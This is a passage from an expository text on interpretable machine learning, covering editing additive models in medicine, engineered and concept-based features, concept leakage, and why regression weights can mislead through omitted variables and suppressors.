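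Retraining the model without the asthma feature can be worse than deleting the asthma weight. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 wheeze. Asthma affects 15 of those 20 and 5 of the other 80. In the data, asthma lowers a numerical risk score by 0.6, while wheezing has no effect of its own. A linear model with both features gives asthma a weight of −0.6 and wheezing a weight of zero, so deleting the asthma weight removes the whole effect.

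Suppose the hospital drops asthma from the data and retrains the model. In the original model, asthma lowers the scores of patients who wheeze by an average of 0.45 (15/20 × 0.6) and those of other patients by about 0.04 (5/80 × 0.6). The new model therefore gives wheezing a weight of about −0.41, the difference between these averages. Asthmatics who wheeze keep more than two-thirds of the false reassurance, and the five patients who wheeze but don't have asthma now receive it too.

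Editing the finished model is safer but doesn't fully avoid the problem. With real data, training may already have divided the effect of intensive care between asthma and wheezing, and equally accurate models can divide it differently. The asthma graph then shows only part of the effect, so deleting the graph removes only that part.

Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs reflect correlations, and that adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the remaining graphs. Because the related terms are readable too, they argue, anyone who goes through the model will find that lung disease and chest pain also lower the predicted risk, can investigate why, and can remove or redraw those terms as well. They claim only that the model helps people see what in the data needs investigating.

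This is a good answer for terms that look wrong, but medical care can also distort a term that looks right. In the pneumonia model, a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1 to the log-odds, which seems sensible. If doctors treat such fevers urgently, the risk without treatment could be much higher than the graph shows, and a reader of the graph would have no reason to suspect it. The model predicts who dies under the usual care, while the hospital needs to know who would die if sent home. Checking the terms one at a time reveals this difference only when it produces a surprising graph.

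### Tools for editing

A programmer would have to make the edits that Caruana and colleagues described. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors and other experts edit an additive model on screen. Users can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, flatten it, replace it with a straight line or set it to zero. They can also make it rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible. After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy on a sample of patients, and it keeps a history so that users can undo changes.

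A physician on the team used the program on a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis, trained on data from 26,564 patients. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104 °F, with no obvious medical reason. The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. They flattened the dip because it could make a sick child look healthier. They also raised the risk for extremely low blood pressure, even though most such readings are probably errors, because the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues point out that the preference could be reversed in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

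The team also edited a new version of the pneumonia model, deleting the asthma term and removing a drop in risk after age 100. The age edit affected 28 patients in a sample of 5,000 and made two more predictions wrong, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit is good for the few people it affects.

GAM Changer partly addresses the problem of related features. When the user selects a group of patients, it compares how every other feature is distributed in that group and among all patients, then lists the features that differ most. For the patients over 100, it showed that a disproportionate number were women. The user can then see which other groups an edit affects and which other terms to check, but the program does not adjust those terms.

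Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists, recruited through the website of a software library for additive models, to try the program on a model of loan repayment. All seven already used additive models at work. On average, they rated the program 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use. Many already had to remove odd patterns from their models by other means, sometimes because lenders must be able to explain a refusal to the applicant.

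The participants disagreed about what to edit. In the loan model, people with almost no debt had a lower predicted chance of repaying than people with a little debt. Five participants found this plausible, because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway. One said, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." This edit expresses a view about how a lender should treat people rather than correcting a mistake in the data. One participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they liked, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot prevent harmful or malicious edits.

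The study shows that experienced users like the program, but it doesn't test whether their edits make models safer. Wang and colleagues planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital, but their paper reports no patient outcomes.

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) tested the removal of terms on a larger scale in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*. Their model predicts which patients will return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it, based on data from 15,589 stays at a German university hospital. An algorithm first reduced 1,423 features to a model small enough to inspect. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then agreed on criteria for rejecting terms, inspected each term and removed those they considered problematic.

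The final model used 67 features and had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.681 for the 80-curve version before the inspection. Gradient-boosted trees, which nobody could read, scored 0.665, and logistic regression scored 0.587. On a measure better suited to rare outcomes, the additive model fell from 0.130 to 0.119 and the boosted trees scored 0.123, but these differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The inspection therefore reduced accuracy very little. Hegselmann and colleagues also tested the approach on data from an American hospital, where the additive model scored 0.760 and the boosted trees 0.772. They retrained both models for this test, so the results support the method and the choice of features but give no evidence about the particular curves that the physicians had approved.

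A model that is edited directly may no longer predict well, as *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) notes. The paper proposes that the user instead describe the desired curve, and a program then looks for the closest match among additive models that are all about equally accurate. For example, a user might want to remove a jump in the blood pressure curve of a diabetes model. If no accurate model has exactly the requested curve, the program returns one with a smaller jump.

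This safeguard is sensible when the jump is probably noise. It is less suitable for the asthma term, because a model is more accurate on the historical data if it gives asthmatics a low risk. A correct edit may have to reduce accuracy on those data, and a program that requires accuracy could block it.

### What readable parts cost in accuracy

Additive models did well in both of Caruana and colleagues' hospital studies, but those covered only two datasets. In 2012, Lou and colleagues compared models on five regression and six classification datasets. They scaled the errors so that additive models with smooth curves averaged 1.00. On that scale, linear and logistic regression averaged 1.45, the best additive method 0.95 and random forests 0.84. The best additive method thus closed most of the gap between linear models and random forests, but the error of random forests was still about 12%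 lower. None of these additive models included pair terms.

The 2026 benchmark by Billa and colleagues is much larger, with 137 regression and 79 classification datasets. Explainable boosting machines, the open-source version of the additive models above, came first in regression, although their lead over symbolic regression was not statistically significant in a direct comparison. Linear models were near the bottom. In classification, the boosting machines had a slight advantage, and most other methods were hard to tell apart. The benchmark contains no black-box models, so it can help someone choose between readable methods but cannot show how much accuracy they give up by not using a black box.

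*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) does include a black box, XGBoost, which adds up hundreds of decision trees. The study compares it with explainable boosting machines on 24 datasets, using fixed settings for every method. The results vary widely:

| Dataset and measure | Additive, no pairs | Additive with pairs | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
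| Adult (income), accuracy | 87.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Churn (customers who leave), accuracy | 88.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Phoneme (speech sounds), accuracy | 82.7% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| Bike Sharing (hourly rentals), typical error | 100.2 | 54.8 | 39.4 |
| Airfoil (noise), typical error | 4.54 | 2.05 | 1.54 |

The study counts a difference only if it is larger than the variation between test runs. XGBoost beats the additive model without pairs on 16 of the 24 datasets and loses on two. Against the model with pairs, it wins on 11 and loses on four. Most of its wins are in regression. Using readable parts therefore lowers predictive performance substantially on some datasets and not at all on others, and a team can check the effect on its own data by training both models.

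In the bicycle data, rentals on working days peak when people travel to and from work, while rentals on days off have a single broad peak around midday. An additive model without pair terms averages the two patterns, as it did with fertiliser on dry and irrigated land. Pair terms correct much of this error, but they spread the effect of the hour over one curve and seven heat maps.

As a compromise, the paper's own method gives a feature several curves and uses simple conditions to choose between them. In the simplest version of the bicycle model, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. This version has a typical error of 73.7, and allowing up to four curves per feature reduces the error to 62.4. Across the 24 datasets, the method is never clearly worse than an additive model without pairs, and it adds only about eight curves on average. Where XGBoost is better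 than that additive model, the method typically closes about a third of the gap.

The curves are easier to read than heat maps, but they don't always show the full effect of a change. In the simplest bicycle model, the curves for temperature and year also depend on whether it is before or after 6:30 a.m. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 therefore changes the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's own curve shows. The graph marks the place with a dotted line and an arrow, but a reader has to check the temperature and year to find the exact amount.

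## What happens when the inputs have no plain meaning?

Doctors could question the asthma term in the pneumonia model because they knew what asthma is and how hospitals treat it. If the feature had been named V17, they would have had no reason to doubt its graph. Lipton therefore calls a model decomposable only if each input is interpretable on its own. He points out that a linear model often needs heavily engineered features, which people compute from the raw data because a simple model cannot, to match a neural network's accuracy. Someone who chooses the linear model then gains algorithmic transparency (the guarantee of a unique solution) but loses decomposability, because the engineered features are hard to interpret.

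### Thirteen measurements or 1,040 features

Lipton's evidence comes from *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016), which used records of 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit to predict which of 128 diagnoses each patient had. The raw data are 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, arranged by the hour. Many hourly values are missing because staff check vital signs about once an hour but order some blood tests only about once a day.

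Logistic regression only adds up weighted inputs, so it cannot compute the maximum of a series or how much the series varies. The researchers therefore computed 12 statistics for each of the 13 measurements, including its first and last values, its maximum and its slope over time. Eight more features describe when staff took the measurement. Computing all 20 for the whole stay and for three parts of it gives 4 × 20 × 13 = 1,040 features.

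| Model | Inputs | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Hourly values and flags for missing ones | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression | 1,040 engineered features | 0.847 |
| Recurrent neural network, which processes the hours in order | Hourly values and flags for missing ones | 0.873 |

The engineered features close about half of the gap. Many of them are easy to understand, such as the highest temperature in the first 12 hours, but others are not, such as the standard deviation of a row of 0s and 1s that marks the hours without a glucose value. Over 12 hours, this standard deviation is 0.28 if staff measured glucose either once or 11 times, and 0.5 if they measured it six times. It is hard to think of a medical explanation for a weight on this quantity.

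The features also overlap, since the model includes a measurement's first value, its last value and the difference between them. The difference cannot change while the other two stay the same, so the usual interpretation of a weight does not apply. With such features, the linear model would have no unique solution if the researchers had not added a penalty on large weights.

Neither model is decomposable here. The linear model loses readability, and a network of this size has more than 200,000 parameters without a plain meaning. The network's advantage is limited to its inputs. A doctor can ask how the prediction would change if the patient's temperature were higher, which is harder with the linear model, where temperature appears in 80 overlapping features.

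### When the raw data are the unreadable part

In other cases, the engineered features are easier to understand than the raw data. Each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, from which a program can compute five quantities with plain meanings: the average brightness, the brightness of the outline, the number of corners, the width and the height. A decision tree with three levels of tests on these quantities classifies 33% of the training images correctly. The tests make sense; for example, the tree predicts "1" if the digit is less than 7.5 pixels wide, and it uses the number of corners to tell 4s from 7s.

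A tree of the same depth that tests single pixels is right 50% of the time. The tree with readable features needs about ten levels to do as well. (Guessing would give 10%, and a tree with three levels has only eight leaves, so neither small tree can predict all ten digits.)

Each test in the pixel tree checks whether a certain pixel is brighter than a threshold. The test is clear in a literal sense, but it is hard to say why a bright pixel at that spot should suggest a 3 rather than a 5. The pixel matters because it belongs to a stroke, but the test covers only the pixel. So whether people can make sense of an input on its own matters more than whether the input is raw.

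Readable engineered features do not always reduce accuracy much. For the logistic regression in the pneumonia project, medical experts divided age and other measurements into ranges, such as 64 to 68 and 69 to 72. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by only about 0.01.

### A plain name with an unclear value

Even a familiar input such as heart rate can have misleading values. In the pneumonia data, 91% of the patients have a heart rate of 0, which means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues found the problem because the graph of risk against heart rate looked odd. Risk was high for rates of 10 to 30 and of 125 to 200, but the model made no distinctions among rates from 40 to 120. No patient had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because all such patients counted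 as normal and were recorded as 0.

Someone who took the graph at face value might conclude that the model had learned how risky a heart rate of 80 is, even though its training data contained no recorded rates of 80. If the hospital later bought monitors that recorded 80 as 80, the model would have no relevant data on which to base its predictions. In a linear model with a weight of 0.005 per beat, a recorded rate of 80 would add 0.4 to the log-odds of death, while a recorded 0 would add nothing. The model would therefore predict 49% higher odds of death for the same patient if someone entered 80 instead of 0.

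Most patients also have a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can reveal kidney damage. The model predicts a lower risk for these patients, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors typically don't order the test for people who seem healthy. If so, the term partly reflects the doctors' judgement rather than the patient's blood. Such judgements can be very informative. In the study of intensive care, a recurrent network given only which values were missing had an AUC of 0.841, higher than the 0.824 of logistic regression with the hourly values.

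A common remedy is to add a flag, a feature that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 otherwise. Suppose glucose on a scale from 0 to 1 has a weight of 2, its flag has a weight of 0.6, and missing values appear as 0. A patient without a glucose test then has 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 added to their score, the same as a patient with a glucose value of 0.3. Lipton and colleagues show that a flag in a linear model can only fill in the same value for everyone whose test is missing. In the pneumonia data, a flag could not separate missing heart rates from normal ones, because both appear as 0.

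### Units, zero points and categories

Even when the values are clear, the weights depend on how people prepare the data. Analysts often standardise a feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes weights easier to compare. In the winter bicycle model, each degree adds 160.5 rentals. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 °C, the standardised weight is 642. In a city with a standard deviation of 8 °C, the weight would be 1,284, although a degree has the same effect in both cities.

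Moving a feature's zero point can change the weight of a different feature if the two interact. Consider this model:

score = 5 + 2 × age − 4 × dose + 0.1 × age × dose

The weight of −4 suggests that a higher dose lowers the score. If the analyst instead measures age as years above 50, the same model becomes:

score = 105 + 2 × (age − 50) + 1 × dose + 0.1 × (age − 50) × dose

Now the weight on dose is +1. A 60-year-old with a dose of 2 still scores 129 in both versions. The weight on dose is the effect of dose when the age input is zero, which means a newborn in one version and a 50-year-old in the other.

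Categories cause a similar problem. A linear model cannot multiply "summer" by a number, so analysts usually choose one category as the reference and give each of the others a feature that is 1 or 0. The full-year bicycle model uses winter as its reference. With summer as the reference, its weights for temperature would be:

| Weight | Reference: winter | Reference: summer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | +160.5 | −61.5 |
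| Extra for winter | none | +222.0 |
| Extra for spring | −50.7 | +171.3 |
| Extra for summer | −222.0 | none |
| Extra for autumn | +27.2 | +249.2 |

Both versions make the same predictions, but the weight labelled "temperature" is positive in one and negative in the other. A reader has to know the reference category to interpret the weight.

These changes only rewrite the same function, but if the analyst retrains the model with a penalty on large weights, the predictions can change. Measuring a length in millimetres instead of metres, for example, makes its weight a thousand times smaller, so the penalty hardly affects it. Using a single feature that numbers the seasons from 1 to 4 would also change the predictions, because a linear model would have to change its prediction by the same amount from winter to spring as from spring to summer.

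### Concept bottleneck models

Nobody can write down a formula that measures "hooked beak" from pixels, but a neural network can learn to recognise one. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this to give a simple model readable inputs. Their models have two parts:

1. A neural network takes the image and produces a score for each of a list of concepts that people have chosen.
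2. A second, smaller model takes only these scores and makes the prediction.

Training the first part requires images in which people have labelled the concepts. One of the two applications identifies 200 species of birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Its second part is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept scores, as in logistic regression. The other application grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. Its second part is a small neural network, which takes named concepts as inputs but combines them through calculations that have no names. In both applications, the large network that turns pixels into concept scores remains opaque.

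Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. Independent training trains the second part on the true concept labels. Sequential training finishes the first part, then trains the second on the scores the first predicts. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to get the concepts and the final answer right.

| Model | Typical error on knees (grades 0 to 3) | Birds misclassified |
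| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck does not worsen predictions on knees, and it lowers accuracy on birds by a few percentage points. It also lets people correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the bone-spur score, and the second part of the model recalculates the grade. In a simulation, replacing two of the ten concept scores with the true values reduced the error on knees from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

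### Concept leakage

The second part is only readable if the scores mean what their names suggest. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so the correct answer for both concepts was always "no". They trained the concept network first, without reference to the task, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the two scores alone. Half the digits were odd, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

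This is possible because the scores are probabilities. Two images might score 0.001 and 0.004 for "is a 4". Both scores mean "no", but the second network can use the difference. The scores for "is a 4" were correlated (−0.72) with the main way in which the images vary, and that variation alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. This is an example of leakage, in which a concept score carries information that its name does not cover.

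Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage as the extra information that a score has about the answer, compared with the true concept:

leakage = I(score, answer)/H(answer) − I(concept, answer)/H(answer)

H is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the score or concept reduces it. Negative results count as zero. Suppose the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present, and each is independently present half the time. Knowing the true value of one concept removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. If that concept's score encoded the whole answer, knowing the score would remove 100%, and the leakage would be 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

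Ordinary accuracy does not reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial images of 3D shapes, and both got nearly every concept and answer right. They then replaced the concept scores with the true 0s and 1s. One model lost no accuracy, but the other ended up 67 percentage points below what a second part trained on the true values could achieve, because it had relied on the exact scores.

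Leakage is especially tempting when the concepts are not enough for the task. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, include a dataset with 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them parts that many classes share. A classifier that gets the true concept labels is right only about 12% of the time. They compare "soft" models, which pass on scores such as 0.83, with "hard" models, which pass on only yes or no:

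| Model | Birds, accuracy | 158 classes with 40 concepts, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard models | 72–73% | 9–10% |
| Soft models | 70–74% | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network | 73% | 77% |

All the models recognise the 40 concepts with at least 98% accuracy. The soft models must use information that is not in the concept labels to get from 12% to over 70%, so an explanation in terms of the 40 concepts leaves out most of what they use.

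A score can also be based on the wrong evidence. When the benchmark used synthetic pictures of birds with one attribute swapped for another, the models recognised the new attribute only 28–34% of the time. They seem to have memorised which attributes go together in each species. Koh and colleagues' labels make this easy, because they give every bird of a species the same attributes. A network could recognise the species first and infer the beak from it, although the bottleneck is meant to make it work the other way round.

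### Remedies for leakage

The digit experiment shows that training the concept network separately is not enough to prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding a spare, unlabeled score, hoping it would absorb whatever the named concepts lacked. In their test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive, and the model had labels for only two of the numbers. The spare score did not reliably pick up the third, and the named scores still carried information about it. Making the concept representations uncorrelated did not prevent leakage either.

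Parisini and colleagues found that putting more emphasis on getting the concepts right during training reduces leakage but never eliminates it. They also found that a linear second part often makes leakage worse if the true relationship is not linear, because the concept scores then have to encode what the linear layer cannot compute. This happened in seven of nine comparisons. Simplifying the second part so that people can read it can therefore make its inputs harder to interpret.

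*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes training each score to be predictable from its concept label alone, which discourages the score from carrying other information. When Alshami and colleagues tested this method as one of their soft models, it reached 72% on the dataset where the true concepts allow about 12%, so at least with their settings, the scores still carried a lot of other information.

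Hard models are the most effective remedy for leakage in the benchmark and show almost none. On birds, they are about as accurate as the ordinary network. Their accuracy collapses when the concepts are insufficient, but the collapse reveals the gap in the concepts.

Researchers disagree about whether hard models can leak at all. Parisini and colleagues say that they cannot, by definition, while *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) holds that leakage also occurs with binary concepts, in a weaker form. Part of the disagreement is probably about training. Parisini and colleagues train the second part of their hard models on the true concept labels, so its training data never includes the concept network's mistakes. If it were trained on the network's predicted answers instead, it could learn to use a pattern in those mistakes, even though each answer was only yes or no.

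One way to check a finished design is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain. The labels then contain no information about the images, so a model that relies only on its concepts should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test and one other. Its own method shows no sign of leakage, while a model that works without human concept labels leaks strongly.

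A low leakage score is not always good, though. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), three designs have leakage scores between 0.05 and 0.11, and a fourth has 0.002. The fourth has such a low score because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer from the image.

Parisini and colleagues recommend first training a classifier on the true concept labels. If even a complex classifier is not accurate enough and no more labels are available, they consider the task unsuitable for this approach. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) objects that incomplete concepts are normal in practice, so models often need some leakage to be useful. He considers leakage benign if the model stays accurate and people can still improve its predictions by correcting concepts. To encourage this, he trains models to perform well when all the concepts have their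 true values.

But a doctor will rarely check every concept, and correcting only some of them can do harm. Suppose a model computes the first concept minus the second, and both are really 0. If it mistakenly predicts 1 for both, the errors cancel and the result is correct. Correcting only the first changes the result from 0 to −1. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that Espinosa Zarlenga's training method does not reliably prevent such harm. They add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept makes the prediction worse. Combining the two methods made harmful corrections substantially rarer and less severe, without reducing accuracy on the concepts or the task.

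## Why can a weight mislead when its input is clear?

A weight can mislead even when its input is as clear as whether someone has had a flu vaccination. Lipton notes that people could describe a linear model's weights as "strengths of association" between each feature and the target. But he warns that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age, infancy or a weak immune system. He gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

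### How a weight depends on the other features

Suppose that half of a population of 1,000 people are elderly, and that each person's risk of flu is:

risk = 0.10 + 0.20 × elderly − 0.05 × vaccinated

The vaccine lowers everyone's risk by 5 percentage points. If 80% of the elderly and 20% of the younger people get vaccinated, there are four groups:

| Group | People | Risk | Expected cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
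| Elderly, vaccinated | 400 | 25% | 100 |
| Elderly, not vaccinated | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Younger, vaccinated | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Younger, not vaccinated | 400 | 10% | 40 |

A linear regression with both age and vaccination as features recovers the formula, so vaccination gets a weight of −0.05. A regression without age can only compare the flu rates of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Of the 500 vaccinated people, 105 catch flu (21%), compared with 70 of the 500 others (14%), so vaccination gets a weight of +0.07.

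Both regressions have a unique solution, and neither is wrong. An insurer who knows only that a customer is vaccinated should expect a risk of 21%. But it would be wrong to conclude from the weight of +0.07 that the vaccine causes flu.

Statisticians can calculate the change with the omitted-variable formula. If the full model is b0 + b1x1 + b2x2, then leaving out x2 changes the weight of x1 to:

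b1 + b2 × k

k is the slope from a regression that predicts x2 from x1. In the example, 80% of vaccinated people are elderly, compared with 20% of the others, so k is 0.6 and the new weight is −0.05 + 0.20 × 0.6 = +0.07. If the model keeps several features, k is the weight of x1 in a regression that predicts the missing feature from all the features kept. Leaving out a feature doesn't change the weight of x1 only if the missing feature's weight is zero or k is zero.

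The weight can therefore change even if the vaccine and the disease stay the same. If a campaign persuaded 80% of younger people to get vaccinated, k would fall to zero and the model without age would again give vaccination a weight of −0.05. If instead 62.5% of the elderly and 37.5% of the others got vaccinated, k would be 0.25 and the weight would be exactly zero. Vaccinated and unvaccinated people would then catch flu equally often (17.5%), even though the vaccine lowers the risk in both age groups.

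*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* analyses a similar case, in which half of the treated patients die, and so do half of the untreated patients. The death rate is 56% for one sex and 40% for the other, and sex is also related to who gets the treatment. Adding sex to the regression therefore gives the treatment a non-zero weight, even though treatment and death are unrelated across all patients.

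A weight can mislead when a relevant feature is missing from the model because nobody recorded it. The asthma term in the pneumonia model is arguably an example, with intensive care as the missing feature. Adding more features does not always help, because a larger model can give weights to features unrelated to the target.

### Suppressor variables

Suppose someone wants to know how much honey is in a jar without opening it. They know the weight of the full jar, x1, and the weight of the same jar when empty, x2. If y is the weight of the honey and d is the weight of the glass:

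x1 = y + d

x2 = d

The difference x1 − x2 always predicts y exactly. This model gives the full jar (x1) a weight of +1 and the empty jar (x2) a weight of −1. But if the amount of honey is independent of the type of jar, x2 alone doesn't help predict y. It is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but gets a weight because it cancels noise in another feature.

Everyone knows how jars work, so nobody would conclude that heavy jars tend to contain less honey. This kind of mistake is easier to make with brain recordings, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe with the same equations in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one channel picks up the brain signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first.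 A researcher who took large weights as a sign of relevant brain activity would wrongly locate some of it at the second channel. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

The irrelevant channel can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second only 0.04, but their weighted sum reaches 0.92. The large weight is therefore necessary for good predictions and is not a training error.

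### Haufe's correction

Haufe and colleagues propose multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. Suppose that the honey and the glass each have a variance of 1. Then the full jar has a variance of 2, the empty jar has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The corrected values are:

full jar: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

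empty jar: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

With a single output, the general formula also divides by the variance of the model's output, which is 1 here. The weights show how to calculate the honey from the measurements, while the corrected values show how the measurements depend on the honey. An extra gram of honey adds a gram to the full jar and nothing to the empty one. The weights and corrected values agree, up to scaling, when the inputs are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of brain data.

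They tested the correction on 100 artificial datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and other noise 30%. They then measured how closely the weights of a logistic regression matched the true pattern of the signal:

| Version of logistic regression | Correlation of weights with true pattern |
| --- | --- |
| No penalty | 0.44 |
| Penalty that sets many weights to zero | 0.65 |
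| Penalty that shrinks large weights | 0.76 |

After the correction, all three versions had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. Without it, they gave large weights to an area that contained only the distractor. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. A model with few non-zero weights is easier to read, but the weights that remain can still belong to suppressors.

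For ordinary linear regression, however, the correction gives a result proportional to the covariance between each feature and the target, which anyone can calculate without training a model. This result describes the data one feature at a time and leaves out how the model combines the features.

The correction can also hide a real effect. In the version of the flu example where vaccinated and unvaccinated people catch flu equally often, vaccination has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.0625 with old age. The corrected value for vaccination is −0.05 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.0625 = 0. The vaccine appears irrelevant although it works, so the original weight of −0.05 is the better guide. Vaccination and the empty jar both have a weight but no overall association with the target. We need knowledge of vaccines and jars to tell that only vaccination affects its target.

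It is less clear how often weights mislead in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that Haufe and colleagues' examples have unusually weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting patient and added artificial signals of different strengths to some of the channels. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier to tell the trials with added signals from the others. Channels without an added signal rarely had one of the ten largest weights, and false positives disappeared when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that people can trust the weights in some cases, but admit that it is hard to know whether a particular dataset is one of them.

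### Do explanation methods avoid the problem?

Many methods are meant to measure how important each feature is to a trained model. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested a range of them on artificial images, where they knew which pixels were related to the class. Most of the methods did not distinguish these pixels from suppressors.

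Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out why by deriving formulas for a problem with two features. Several of the methods they studied are simple enough to apply to the honey jars. If the honey and the glass both follow normal distributions with a variance of 1, the results are:

| Method | Full jar | Empty jar |
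| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation importance: rise in squared error after shuffling the feature's values | 4 | 2 |
| Partial dependence: slope of the average prediction when every jar gets the same value of the feature | 1 | −1 |
| M-plot: slope of the average prediction among jars that really have each value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Haufe's correction | 1 | 0 |

Shuffling the empty weights could pair a full weight of 700 grams with an empty weight of 900 grams, which implies a negative amount of honey. Partial dependence also uses impossible combinations. The M-plot and the correction account for heavier glass making the full jar heavier too, so the effects of the full and empty weights cancel.

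SHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction among the features, has a version that accounts for correlations between them, but Wilming and colleagues show that this version still assigns importance to suppressors. They also acknowledge that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target. If a feature carries a little information about the target and also cancels noise, it is unclear how much importance a correct method should assign to it.

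### Does the weight describe the model or the world?

One reply is that the weight of −1 correctly describes the model. If someone enters an empty weight that is 10 grams higher and changes nothing else, the prediction falls by 10 grams. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish between auditing a model to find out how it behaves and using it to learn about the world. Predictions for impossible jars might interest an auditor but are of little use to a scientist.

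In the later paper *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that an accurate description of a model is not enough for what people usually want to use it for. A doctor may want to check that the model relies on medically sensible features, and a researcher may hope to discover the causes of a disease. Haufe and colleagues hold that a method for such purposes should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They apply the same criticism to linear and additive models, since someone who does not know how the data came about can misread even a simple model.

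Their concern matters for anyone who edits a model. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in both sexes but whose blood marker has a different normal level in men and women. Suppose the marker is normally 50 in women and 60 in men, and the disease raises it by 10. A model can then diagnose everyone correctly with this score, which is 0 for healthy people and 10 for sick people:

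score = marker − 50 − 10 × male

An auditor might object to the weight on sex because sex is unrelated to the disease, and delete the term. Healthy men would then score 10, the same as sick women, because the term had removed a difference between the sexes that had nothing to do with the disease. Centring the term before deleting it, as Caruana and colleagues do, would lower all the scores by 5, but these two groups would still score the same.

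Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all, because the model's output is independent of the suppressor. If someone pours the honey into a heavier jar, both measurements rise and the prediction stays the same. The prediction changes only if someone alters the recorded weight of the empty jar but not that of the full one. Whether the model uses the jar's weight therefore depends on which of these changes is meant.

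The standard interpretation of a weight, which requires the other features to stay the same, is still correct despite this criticism. Among full jars that weigh 700 grams, those with heavier glass do contain less honey. Describing a weight as the "strength of association" is misleading because it leaves out this condition.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Keeping the other features the same also means different things for different features. Medical papers often describe the patients in their first table and list all the weights of a regression in the second. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) explains why readers should not interpret every row of the second table the same way.

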